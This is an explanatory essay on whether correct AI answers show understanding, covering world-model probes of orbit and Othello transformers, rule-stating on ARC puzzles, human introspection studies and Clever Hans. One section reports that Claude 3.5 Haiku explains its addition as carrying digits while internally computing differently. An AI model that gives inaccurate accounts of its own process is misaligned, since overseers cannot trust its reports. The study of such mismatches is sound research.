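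A person who thinks in terms of Newton's laws should treat two planets alike if their masses, positions and velocities are the same, whatever the new task is. These quantities make up the state of the system. In a board game the state is the arrangement of the pieces, and different sequences of moves can lead to the same state. In its simplest form, the test, which the team calls an inductive bias probe, works as follows:

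1. Choose the world model to test for, and list its states.
2. Invent a small data set by giving each state an output of 0 or 1 at random.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the network on that data set, and record its predictions for inputs that the data set left out.
4. Repeat with many invented data sets. Vafa and colleagues used 100.
5. Compare the predictions for pairs of inputs.

The comparison yields two scores. A network respects state if it gives the same output to inputs in the same state, and it distinguishes state if it gives different outputs to inputs in different states:

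Respecting state = share of same-state pairs with the same output

Distinguishing state = 1 − share of different-state pairs with the same output

Suppose inputs A and B belong to state 1, and inputs C and D belong to state 2. The table shows what a network might predict after fine-tuning on four invented data sets.

| Outputs assigned to states 1 and 2 | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
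| 0 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The same-state pairs are A with B and C with D, which makes eight comparisons over the four data sets. The outputs match in seven of them, so the score for respecting state is 7/8, or 0.875. The exception is in the third row, where the network gives A and B different outputs. The other four pairs have different states, which makes sixteen comparisons. The outputs match in ten of them, with none in the first row, four in the second, two in the third and four in the fourth. The score for distinguishing state is therefore 1 − 10/16, or 0.375.

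A perfect network would score 1 for respecting state here and 0.5 for distinguishing it, because both states have the same output in two of the four data sets. A network that always output 0 would also score 1 for respecting state, but 0 for distinguishing it, so the test needs both scores. Vafa and colleagues rescale their published results so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative on both measures.

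The test has to be more general for orbits, because masses, positions and velocities vary continuously. The researchers invented outputs that were simple functions of these quantities, and compared the network with a program given the quantities directly. The network often gave similar outputs for very different states and different outputs for nearly identical ones.

### Taxi routes and Othello

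The probe grew out of earlier attempts to find world models in networks. In 2024 Vafa and other colleagues trained a transformer on directions for taxi rides in New York. As Vafa describes it, the network could find shortest paths between new points, so the team reconstructed the street map that its routes implied. The map included streets that don't exist. Vafa now thinks behaviour on new tasks is a better test than such a reconstruction, since people want foundation models as tools for new problems.

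The Othello studies had been more encouraging. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) introduced Othello-GPT, the network whose moves changed when researchers edited its internal record of the board. The original probes had to be fairly complicated to read that record, but later researchers found that simple linear probes were enough if they labelled each piece as "mine" or "yours" rather than black or white. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes how the network updates its record of the board and then uses it to find legal moves. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) tested seven kinds of language model and also found support for an internal board.

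Vafa and colleagues applied their probe to Othello too. Their transformer's top-ranked move was legal 99.9% of the time, but the model scored only 0.70 for respecting state and 0.62 for distinguishing state. When they fine-tuned networks to output the whole board, the predicted boards often contained errors but still allowed exactly the same legal moves as the true boards. The networks seemed to retain only as much of the board as they needed to produce a legal move.

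Another result makes the scores harder to interpret. A transformer that had never seen a game of Othello scored 0.71 and 0.84, so by these measures training on millions of games had made the network slightly worse. Yet when both networks learned to identify which colour had more pieces, the trained one was right 96% of the time and the untrained one 75%. Training had evidently taught the first network something useful about the board that the probe's small data sets did not reveal.

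### Bins, noise and memory

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, set out to explain why the orbit network had not learned Newton's law. They began with the 7,000 bins, which the network treats as separate symbols, each starting out with an unrelated string of random numbers. A person can see that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501, but the network has to learn from the data which bins are close together.

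Liu and colleagues examined the trained network that Vafa's team had released. They used a linear probe to recover each bin's coordinate from the numbers the network used to represent it, with an R² of 0.86. The network had learned only roughly where the bins were, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds. A network with such a poor map would have difficulty calculating gravity, which depends on distance. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a better map could exist in a form that a linear probe would miss.

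In smaller experiments, on a point moving back and forth along a line, they found a relation between the quality of the map, the number of bins V and the number of training positions D:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

According to this formula, doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data to produce an equally good map. Using fewer bins improved the map far more than lengthening the network's internal strings of numbers, but fewer bins means wider bins, and very wide bins make the predictions coarse.

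One can avoid bins by giving the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that it worked less well. Liu and colleagues explain that small errors build up because a network predicting a long path uses its own predictions as inputs for the next ones. After seeing 50 positions and generating 50 more, their first network often predicted that the planet would fall into the sun or fly out into space. They fixed this by adding small random errors to the earlier positions during training, which taught the network to correct them. With the right amount of random error, networks that used ordinary numbers predicted orbits better than the best networks with bins, at every amount of data they tried.

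The remaining change concerned how much of the past the network could see. In Newton's physics, two recent positions are enough to predict the next one. If the interval between observations is Δt and the star's pull gives the planet an acceleration a, then:

next position ≈ current position + (current position − previous position) + a(Δt)²

Suppose a planet is on a circular orbit of radius 1, in units where its acceleration towards the star is also 1, and Δt is 0.2. It is at (1, 0) and was at (0.980, −0.199) one step earlier. If it continued in a straight line at the same speed, it would reach (1.020, 0.199). The star's pull reduces the x coordinate by 0.04, so the planet's actual next position is (0.980, 0.199). A network given only two positions must compute this correction, but one given a hundred can instead find the ellipse they lie on and continue round it.

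Liu and colleagues trained networks with different context lengths, the number of past positions each network received. They used linear probes to look for the force on the planet and for features of its elliptical orbit, such as length, width and orientation.

| Positions available | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | About 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 | About 0.9 | About 0.998 |

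Intermediate context lengths gave intermediate results. The networks with more context also made more accurate predictions, especially far ahead, because an error in one position matters less when the network can use many others. Someone choosing between these networks by accuracy would have picked the one that fitted ellipses.

These experiments show that the failure Vafa and colleagues found depended on their particular set-up and that transformers can represent gravitational force, but not that the two-position network had learned all of Newton's law. Liu and colleagues used simpler data, with one planet and a star whose mass never changed, so the network could learn how force depends on distance but not on the star's mass. They also didn't repeat the force fine-tuning or the inductive bias probe. They didn't test whether the network used the force to make its predictions, although it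 is hard to see how it could predict well from two positions without using something equivalent.

Liu says in a blog post about the work, *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, that the transformer Vafa's team studied was learning Kepler's laws. This may be true, but the evidence for ellipses comes from networks that Liu and colleagues trained themselves. They examined the original network only for its map of the coordinates, so it is still unclear how that network made such accurate predictions.

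### Did the test destroy the evidence?

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, attribute the failure Vafa's team found to fine-tuning. They repeated the orbit experiment and used a linear probe to look for the force without changing the network's weights. On new solar systems, the probe's estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with the true forces. A similar probe applied directly to the planets' positions reached only 0.45, so much of the accuracy came from the network's processing. After fine-tuning with the method Vafa's team used, the correlation was 0.05. For Jupiter it was about −0.9, as though the sun pushed the planet away.

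They found that fine-tuning had mostly changed the network's deeper layers, which then contained less information about the planet's speed and distance. All the stars in the fine-tuning examples had the same mass. Internò and colleagues think that such narrow data led the network to discard information it needed elsewhere.

Their own evidence for Newton's law is incomplete. A correlation of 0.91 accounts for about 83% of the variation in the force, and the probe's estimates were wrong by about 25% on average. Symbolic regression on those estimates found a 1/r² term, but also an extra term that depended on distance and the star's mass.

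Vafa and colleagues could also accept most of these results. They wanted to know what the network would do with a new task, and information that disappears as soon as the network starts learning that task does little to help with it. The network may have contained a fairly good record of the force and still had no tendency to rely on it, like the person in Chen and colleagues' example who keeps misapplying Newton's law.

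Internò and colleagues also found the opposite error in simulations of exploding stars. One network predicted the explosions badly, and a linear probe estimated their energy with an average error of 140%. Full fine-tuning reduced this to 18%, apparently because the network learned something new in the process. Testing a network after fine-tuning can therefore underestimate or overestimate what it had learned before.

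### Is fitting an ellipse a wrong mechanism?

Yuan and Liu (2026), in *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?*, give a simple example of two laws that can predict the same orbit. In one, the pull on an object weakens with the square of its distance from the centre, as gravity does, while in the other it grows in proportion to distance, like the pull of a spring. If both pulls have a strength of 1 at a distance of 1, they produce exactly the same circular orbit there, so even a perfect recording of it could not show which law applies.

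The two laws make different predictions when the object is released from rest at a distance of 2, because the pull there is 1/4 under the first law and 2 under the second. After 0.4 units of time, the object's distances from the centre under the two laws differ by about 0.14. If each measurement has a typical error of 0.1, someone choosing between the laws after one release will be wrong about 25% of the time. After 16 releases, they will be wrong about 0.3% of the time. Repeated measurements of the circular orbit would not help them choose, because both laws predict the same orbit.

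Newton's law implies that a lone planet moves in an ellipse, so fitting an ellipse and applying Newton's law are both correct on the simulated orbits. Liu argues from this that there can be more than one good world model. People can likewise predict where a ball will land by continuing its curve, without calculating any forces.

On Grimm's view, a network that fits ellipses should be judged by how well it could predict what would happen if things were different. It could correctly predict the path of a planet on a longer or narrower ellipse. But suppose a push makes a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1 move 10% faster, so that it swings out to a distance of about 1.53. A network that fits one ellipse to its last hundred positions would at first continue the old circle, and then try to fit a single curve to positions from before and after the push. The two-position network would need only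 two observations after the push to predict correctly again. Neither could predict what would happen if the star became twice as heavy, because the star's mass never varied in their training.

Grimm could therefore say that the ellipse network grasps how a planet's later positions depend on the shape of its orbit, but not why the orbit has that shape. The two-position network comes closer to understanding why, even though its predictions are less accurate.

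Ellipses are easier to defend on Elgin's account. They are a literally true description of the orbits in these simulations. Real planets pull on one another, so for them an ellipse is a felicitous falsehood. But Elgin would require the network to recognise where ellipses fail, as they do for the chaotic motion that can occur when three bodies attract one another strongly, and nothing in the experiments suggests that it could.

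A false law can still predict well. *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (2026) tested whether language-model agents could discover the laws of simulated universes. In one trial, an agent's own analysis suggested that drag increased with roughly the 1.54th power of speed, but the agent chose the familiar law in which drag is proportional to speed because it was simpler. Its predictions were off by only about 2%, even though it had misidentified the mechanism that slowed the objects down.

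The ellipse network's method works because the orbits are ellipses. It correctly describes their shape but offers no explanation of their cause, right or wrong. An observer who concluded from the accurate predictions that the network had learned the law of gravity would be mistaken.

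## Correct answers with a wrong or unintended account of why

The orbit networks did not explain their predictions, so researchers had to look for an explanation in the networks' internal activity. A language model can state its reasons, so when it solves a puzzle, we can ask what rule it used and compare that rule with the one the puzzle's designer intended.

### Asking for the rule as well as the answer

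The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, is a set of puzzles that François Chollet published in 2019 to test humanlike reasoning. Each puzzle shows a few example pairs of coloured grids. A single rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In 2024 a preview version of OpenAI's model o3 solved 88% of one set of these puzzles, which Chollet called a genuine breakthrough.

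In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked whether such scores show competence, the general ability that the puzzles are meant to measure. They used ConceptARC, a simpler set of 480 tasks about 16 concepts such as "inside and outside", with ten puzzles per concept and three test grids per puzzle.

They tested o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the same three models that Vafa's team had tested on orbits. For each task, the model had to give both the finished grid and the rule in words. In the text version, each grid was a block of digits, with 0 for black, 1 for blue and so on. The choice of digits was arbitrary. The researchers then read the rules and sorted them into three classes:

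- A correct-intended rule fits all the examples and uses the concept the designers had in mind.
- A correct-unintended rule fits all the examples but relies on something else.
- An incorrect rule fails to fit the examples.

A rule in any class can accompany a right or wrong final grid, because the classes depend only on the examples and the designers' intentions.

In one task, the input is a row of coloured cells and the answer is the colour in the middle. A human participant and o3 both gave that rule. Claude's rule was to find the digits that occur least often and return the second smallest of them, or the only one if there is just one. This rule fits all the examples and produces the right grid. Some invented rows show how it can succeed or fail.

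| Row | Digit in the middle | Least frequent digits | Answer by Claude's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 3 6 3 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 4 8 | 4 | 1, 4, 8 | 4 |
| 4 1 8 | 1 | 1, 4, 8 | 4 |
| 1 9 8 | 9 | 1, 8, 9 | 8 |

Claude's rule works for the first two rows but fails for the third, where two cells have changed places. It also fails for the fourth, which looks the same as the second but uses 9 instead of 4 as the code for yellow.

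Some correct grids depended even more on luck. In a task about horizontal and vertical shapes, the examples left only two plausible answers, a line along the top or a line down the right side. o3's rule did not include the feature that decides between them, so it would be right about half the time.

### How often the rule was the intended one

With text input and a medium allowance for reasoning, o3 produced the right grid in 77% of tasks, Gemini in 66% and Claude in 60%. People got 73% right in an earlier study that showed them the puzzles as images.

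In runs where the models could also write and execute Python code, about 27% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule. The figure was about the same for Gemini and about 19% for Claude. For people, it was about 7%.

| o3's rule, with text input | Right grids | Wrong grids | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct-intended | 264 | 11 | 96% |
| Correct-unintended | 76 | 61 | 55% |
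| Incorrect | 23 | 42 | 35% |

Three more wrong grids came with rules that nobody could classify. All the unintended rules fitted the examples, yet they gave the right grid only slightly more than half the time. Gemini's rule for another puzzle shows why. The puzzle requires removing the top and bottom objects, but Gemini proposed removing the two smallest shapes and using the colour codes to break ties, which worked on the examples and failed on the test grid. Difficulty may explain part of the gap, since o3 may have used unintended rules mainly on hard tasks.

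The models did much worse with images, but their rules suffered less than their grids.

| Model, with Python | Text: right grid | Text: intended rule | Images: right grid | Images: intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 57.3% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 57.5% | 6.9% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 46.0% | 5.8% | 23.5% |

With images, all three models found the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid. They often misjudged the size of a grid or put an object slightly out of place. The researchers found such errors in about half of o3's answers and more than three quarters of Gemini's. Beger and colleagues conclude that accuracy can overestimate competence with text and underestimate it with images. That fits o3 and Gemini well, but with text Claude stated the intended rule slightly more often than it gave the right grid, partly because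 it sometimes lost marks for formatting.

### Comparing the models with people

An unintended rule can be true of every example a solver sees, as Claude's rule about the second-smallest digit was, because any small set of examples fits many rules. But Claude was wrong about what the correct answer depends on. The designers' rule determines the answer, and that rule concerns position. On Grimm's account, a solver who goes by the digits therefore doesn't understand why the answer is right.

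The comparison with people is weaker than it appears from the figures. People saw colours, so they could not have used the order of the digits. Nobody has tested whether people who saw only rows of digits would take the same shortcuts. The researchers reply that they dispute only the inference from high scores on digits to humanlike abstraction. This is fair, but it doesn't show that people are less prone to take shortcuts available to them.

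The researchers also could not classify about 19% of the rules that people gave for correct grids, usually because the rules were unclear. If those rules divided like the rest, about 9% of people's correct grids would have been based on unintended or incorrect rules. If all of them were unintended or incorrect, the figure would be 26%, almost the same as o3's 27%. That assumption is extreme, but the true difference could be smaller than 27% for o3 against 7% for people. The earlier study collected no rules for people's wrong grids.

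Classifying rules also takes judgement. When four researchers independently classified the same 192 rules, pairs agreed about 85% of the time. The models' rules also varied between runs. Over three runs on 48 tasks, a model's rule fell into the same class every time in only about 55% of tasks. The percentages therefore measure how often a model states certain kinds of rule, not a fixed strategy for each puzzle.

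People do settle for rules that don't fully fit. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) studied wrong answers to ARC puzzles. They started from a program that carries out the correct rule, had a language model propose small changes to it, and kept a changed program only if it reproduced someone's wrong answer exactly. They found a matching program for about half of the human errors they examined. In one puzzle, the solver should colour the least common shape red. The most frequent wrong answer matched a program that picks the rightmost shape, a rule that fits the first two examples but not the third.

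About 21% of the human errors that LeGris and colleagues could reproduce came from rules that fitted only some of the examples. Another 1.7% came from rules that fitted every example but still failed the test. For Qwen3.5-27B, an openly available model, the corresponding figures on a smaller set of puzzles were 40% and 6.7%. LeGris and colleagues suggest that people and models both stop searching when a rule seems good enough. They examined only errors, so their study doesn't show how often people's correct answers rest on such rules.

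### Newer models

The three models in the ConceptARC study date from 2025, and scores have risen much higher since. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model solved 97.5% of a set of original ARC puzzles in July 2026. But the score counts correct grids, so it doesn't show which rules the model used to produce them.

In a small test on a later model, GPT-5.2, Beger and colleagues replaced the ten digits in the puzzles with symbols such as "!" and "&" and changed nothing else. In two runs on ARC, accuracy fell from 77% to 63% and from 81% to 67%. On a harder successor to ARC, it fell from about 23% to 17% and from 23% to 13%. The researchers conclude that training on ARC puzzles has made the model depend on the usual digits. They think it may also be using numerical shortcuts, but the drop alone doesn't show this, because grids of punctuation marks may be harder for a language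 model to read. Comparing the model's rules for the two versions would help to separate these explanations.

A clearer example comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple games that players must work out without instructions. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* (May 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 completed the first level of one game in 37 actions, despite wrongly concluding that clicking teleported the active character. The level was easy enough that this mistake did not matter. The second level required matching shapes and pushing them. Opus 4.7 adapted its mistaken theory, deciding that it should click each target to fill it, and never recovered.

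Newer models have largely overcome the difficulty of these games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. A model that plays new levels this efficiently has probably learned much more about how the games work. Opus 4.7's first level is still a good example of success with a wrong theory, but it doesn't show what the best models can do now.

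### Adding one way and describing another

All these results rely on a model's stated rule or theory as a guide to how it reached its answer. To check this, Beger and colleagues compared each ConceptARC rule with the grid that came with it. The rule and grid matched in more than 90% of the cases they examined, and in 98% of o3's answers to the text version.

When a wrong grid matches the model's stated rule, the match is good evidence that the model used that rule, because a different process would be unlikely to make the same mistake. A match is much weaker evidence when the grid is right, because a model that picked the second-smallest digit but claimed to have picked the middle colour would also produce a matching grid.

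In at least one case, a model's answer matched its explanation but came from a different computation. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic. They built an approximate copy of it from more interpretable parts called features, and traced which features led to each answer. They then tested their conclusions by changing the corresponding activity in the original model.

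Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate of the sum with a separate calculation of its last digit. It finds the last digit with a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, much as people use a memorised addition table.

The same feature is also active in text that contains no written sum, such as a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the year of publication is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for two numbers that both end in 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, so the feature helps to produce the answer.

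The researchers also asked the model for the sum in one word and then asked how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. They traced the answer 95 in this conversation and found the same features as before. The first step in the model's explanation is close to what happened, since the model did combine the 6 and the 9 to get a final 5. But it used a rough estimate of the whole sum, instead of carrying the 1, to get the tens digit.

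Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the way the model learns. It learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, most of which presumably describe the school method. Its own method of adding comes from whatever changes to its weights make its answers more accurate, so that method need not match the explanation.

The explanation correctly shows why 36 + 59 equals 95 and is wrong only about why the model wrote "95". A mathematics teacher marking the reply would see no mistake.

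This is a single example, and the researchers' copy reproduces the original model imperfectly. They say their tracing gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try. The model also had to answer in one word. If a model writes out its steps before answering, those steps become part of its input and can help produce the answer, so an account of them may be more accurate, though the same study also describes written-out reasoning that does not match the internal computation.

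### People who misreport their reasons

People make similar mistakes about themselves. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a 1931 experiment in which the psychologist Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords hanging from a ceiling. The cords were too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. The hardest solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord in motion, and they typically found this solution within 45 seconds.

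Fewer than a third of them mentioned the hint, even after persistent questioning. One, a psychology professor, said the idea had come complete, with an image of monkeys swinging from trees. Maier also gave some people a useless hint first, by twirling a weight on a cord, and all of them credited it and denied that the real hint, the moving cord, had helped.

In one of their own experiments, Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 people in a shop to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and almost everyone denied its influence when asked.

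The psychologists think that people often answer such questions by judging what reason would be plausible, not by observing their own thinking. In another experiment that supports this, participants read a file about a woman applying for a job, rated her in four ways, and then estimated how various facts had affected their ratings. These facts differed between versions of the file and included her academic record and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. People who had not read the file also estimated how such facts would affect someone's ratings.

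| Rating | Correlation between participants' reports and the real effects |
|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 |
| Likeability | −0.31 |

Participants were very accurate about what had affected their ratings of intelligence, but the outsiders did just as well, with a correlation of 0.98. Most people know that a good academic record makes a person seem intelligent. For the other three ratings, both groups were about equally inaccurate. So a person's account of her own reasons can be correct simply because a common theory happens to be true in that case.

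Nisbett and Wilson therefore propose a stricter test of self-awareness, in which a person's report must be more accurate than an outsider's guess. Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of its addition fails this test, because anyone who learned arithmetic at school would have guessed that it carried the 1. Even if the account had been right, it would have been poor evidence that the model could observe its own workings.

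The human evidence has weaknesses too. The psychologists chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, though they admit that their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. The shoppers may have denied the effect of position because admitting it would have felt silly. The experiments also don't show that people can never report their reasons accurately. The article has been very influential, but in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) call its legacy mixed because no programme of experiments was then continuing its work.

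Nisbett and Wilson also had to infer what influenced people by comparing groups. Researchers studying Claude could change its internal features and see the effect on a single answer.

### Lacking the right reason and misreporting it

Maier's participants were wrong about where their idea came from, but they knew why it worked. They could presumably have said that a longer cord would swing more slowly or that a weight helps the cord keep swinging. Claude 3.5 Haiku is similar when it adds, at least for sums like 36 + 59. It describes its process wrongly, but its answer depends on both numbers in roughly the right way. The rule about the second-smallest digit is a different failing. If Claude Sonnet 4 did use it, its report was accurate, but the rule had nothing to do with the middle of the row.

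| | It reports the reason it used | It reports a different reason |
|---|---|---|
| **It used a suitable reason** | A solver picks the middle colour and says so. | Claude 3.5 Haiku combines an estimate with a last digit and describes carrying. |
| **It used an unsuitable reason** | A solver picks the second-smallest digit and says so. | A solver picks the second-smallest digit and claims to have picked the middle colour. |

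The o3 answers with the right rule but the wrong grid do not fit easily into this table. In many of them, o3 seems to have found and correctly reported the right reason, but then misread the picture or drew the result badly.

A solver that uses an unsuitable reason but reports a good one is the hardest to detect. In the ConceptARC study, its rule would count as correct-intended and its grid would match the rule. If any of o3's 264 best answers were like this, the study overestimated how often o3 used the intended concept. Changing the order of the cells or the digits that stand for the colours could test for this. A solver that relies on the middle colour would still get the answer right, whatever rule it reported.

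Claude 3.5 Haiku says it adds by carrying, but it actually combines an estimate of the total with a last digit. Both methods give the right answer to every sum, provided the estimate is close enough. As long as the model adds correctly, its answers match its explanation, so asking it different sums would not expose the mistake. The researchers could discover it only by looking inside the model.

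## What a correct outcome is evidence for

Most people who judge an AI system cannot look inside it. They see its answers, and they reason from those to what the system grasps. Set out as an argument, the reasoning goes like this:

1. The system answered the questions on this test correctly.
2. Only a system that grasps what the answers depend on would answer these questions correctly.
3. So the system grasps what the answers depend on.

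Inferring understanding from correct answers requires two premises, that the answers are correct and that only understanding could have produced them. Anyone with an answer key can check the first. The second fails because other mechanisms can produce the same answers. For example, making a verb agree with the nearest noun, rather than with its subject, often gives the correct form.

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains that people misunderstand a concept in only a few predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will make the same mistake in every haiku, so a teacher can detect it with very few questions. The paper calls a set of questions a keystone if no one with a human misunderstanding could answer all of them correctly. Passing a keystone is therefore good evidence that a person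 understands the concept. For a language model, it is equally good evidence only if models don't misunderstand the concept in ways that people never do.

### Weighing two explanations

A correct answer supports one explanation over another if the first made that answer more probable. Bayes' rule gives the amount of support:

odds after the test = odds before the test × (probability of the result under explanation 1 ÷ probability under explanation 2)

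Suppose a system uses either the right mechanism or a substitute, and each would get 95% of a test's items right. A correct answer then multiplies the odds between the two explanations by 0.95/0.95, or 1, so the odds stay the same. Someone who thought the explanations equally likely before the test should still think so after a thousand correct answers. Similarly, the navy's healthy crews were not evidence for the vitamin theory over the acid theory, since both theories predicted them.

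Now suppose the tester finds items on which the right mechanism would succeed 95% of the time and the substitute only 60%. Ten correct answers out of ten multiply the odds by:

(0.95/0.60)¹⁰ ≈ 99

If the explanations were equally likely beforehand, ten correct answers out of ten favour the right mechanism by 99 to 1. If the odds were 99 to 1 against it, ten correct answers make them even. A wrong answer has a probability of 0.05 under the right mechanism and 0.40 under the alternative, so each one multiplies the odds by 0.05/0.40, or 1/8. Starting from even odds, nine correct answers out of ten therefore favour the right mechanism by only about 8 to 1.

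Multiplying the ratios assumes that the items are independent, meaning that success on one does not change the chance of success on the next, whichever mechanism the system uses. If the ten items are one question in ten wordings, and the substitute gets either all of them right or all of them wrong, the ten answers count as one and favour the right mechanism by only 1.6 to 1.

The calculation also compares only two explanations. If a third mechanism would get 95% of the new items right, the result doesn't change its credibility relative to the right one. Testers therefore have to think of a rival before they can choose items that would expose it.

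### Clever Hans

In 1904 many Germans believed that a horse called Clever Hans could think. He answered questions by tapping a hoof, and seemed able to add, read a clock and recognise playing cards. Observers at first suspected a hoax, but Hans could perform even when his trainer, Mr von Osten, was absent, as Mitchell recounts in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*. According to FutureLearn, a commission found no trickery and passed the case to a young psychologist, Oskar Pfungst.

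Hans's success in the absence of his trainer, von Osten, counted against deliberate signalling by von Osten. But every questioner could still have been giving the answer away by accident. As long as the questioner knew the answer, Hans would be expected to get it right whether he was responding to accidental cues or doing arithmetic.

Pfungst's *Clever Hans* describes how he tested whether Hans worked out the answers himself or picked them up from people who knew them. He showed Hans number cards that nobody else could see. For addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the sum. Pfungst also fitted large blinders and had the questioner stand either in or out of Hans's view.

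| Task | Right answers with help available | Right answers without it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a number card | 98% of 42, when the questioner knew the number | 8% of 49, when nobody did |
| Adding two numbers | 29 of 31, when the questioners knew the sum | 3 of 31, when nobody did |
| Tapping a number while wearing blinders | 89% of 56, when Hans saw the questioner | 6% of 35, when he did not |

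The horse Hans tapped 14 times when shown an 8 that nobody else could see, but 8 times when the questioner knew the number. Discomfort from the blinders cannot explain his failures, because he wore them in both conditions.

Pfungst found the signal by watching von Osten. The questioner leaned forward slightly after asking a question, and Hans began to tap. When the taps reached the right number, the questioner's head jerked up slightly and Hans stopped. The movements were involuntary, and Mitchell notes that Hans could still read Pfungst even when Pfungst tried to suppress them.

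Hans had a method that was reliable in the conditions where people normally questioned him, so he was not right by luck. His audience misidentified the method, and so did von Osten, who thought that Hans could hear questions that a person only spoke inwardly. Von Osten seemed to have proved this by covering the horse's ears, after which 95% of the answers were wrong. But when Pfungst repeated the experiment, Hans gave some correct answers with his ears covered. Pfungst attributed von Osten's result to autosuggestion. Presumably, when von Osten expected Hans to fail, he did not give the signal Hans relied on.

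Psychologists describe the audience's mistake as inferring competence from performance, a distinction they take from the linguist Noam Chomsky. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets a standard of success, and competence as its capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who cheats performs well without competence, and a well-prepared student who panics performs badly despite having it. Researchers have four main ways to find out whether performance reflects competence, and each can rule out some rival explanations but not others.

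### New and altered cases

A system that depends on the usual form of a question should do badly when the form changes. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) rewrote problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, in 13 ways. For example, they reversed the order of the words or wrote the text around the edge of a rectangle. They told the models how to undo each change. Average accuracy fell by 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by about half for two smaller models, Nemotron-7B and Qwen3-30B.

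This is good evidence that the two larger models do not depend on the usual layout. It is weaker evidence against memorisation, because the problems came from the 2024 and 2025 competitions. A model that had memorised a solution could unscramble the question and then recall it.

Freshly generated problems address that rival explanation. Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave models lists of statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob" and asked which of two people was further forward. The rule stayed the same while the queue grew from 4 people to 1,024, and every problem came in two equivalent wordings. With 1,024 people, the older model GPT-4.1 was right on 77.5% of the original wordings but answered both wordings correctly for only 57% of problems. GPT-5.4, with high reasoning effort, averaged more than 99% on both wordings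 up to that length. With 2,048 people, it scored 94% on one wording and 65% on the other, although the researchers had also changed the presentation in other ways.

Jiang and Zhai conclude that a finite test can expose a lack of competence, but that success is evidence of competence only within the range tested. As they point out, their own test also fails to rule out another explanation for success. The questions were always about the two people at the ends of the queue. The person at the front appears in only one statement, so a model can answer by finding that statement and ignoring the rest. This shortcut works for a queue of any length, so making the queue longer could not expose it, just as new sums could not expose Hans. A question about two people in the middle could expose it.

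### Transfer to another task

A shortcut for one task is often useless for another that depends on the same rule. The inductive bias probe, which fine-tuned the orbit network on new outputs, relied on this. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, did something similar with ARC, the coloured-grid puzzles. Besides solving a puzzle in the usual way, a model had to use its rule in five other tasks:

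- write a program that carries out the rule
- judge which pairs of grids follow it
- invent a new example
- repair a spoiled example
- work backwards from a finished grid to a possible starting grid

GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 produced the right grid for 84% to 89% of the ordinary puzzles. When the researchers required success on all five further tasks, these three models and two openly available ones passed only 21% to 58% of the puzzles.

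Part of that drop comes simply from requiring more passes. A system that passed each task 90% of the time, independently, would pass all five only 59% of the time. Beger and colleagues therefore made a fairer comparison, using 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had already passed every task. Trying each of the five tasks once exposed a failure in 25.5% of trials, while trying one typical task five times did so in 20.2%. Varying the tasks exposed more failures, but most of these failures look like ordinary unreliability, which repeating a single task would also reveal.

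The researchers also report that models often contradict rules they have stated correctly. When a model had written a correct program but then gave a wrong answer on another task, the answer agreed with the program only 21% of the time. Low agreement is expected, since a correct program will disagree with almost any wrong answer. The model also did each task in a new conversation, so it may have inferred a different rule the second time. Still, the result shows that most of the errors did not come from applying one rule consistently.

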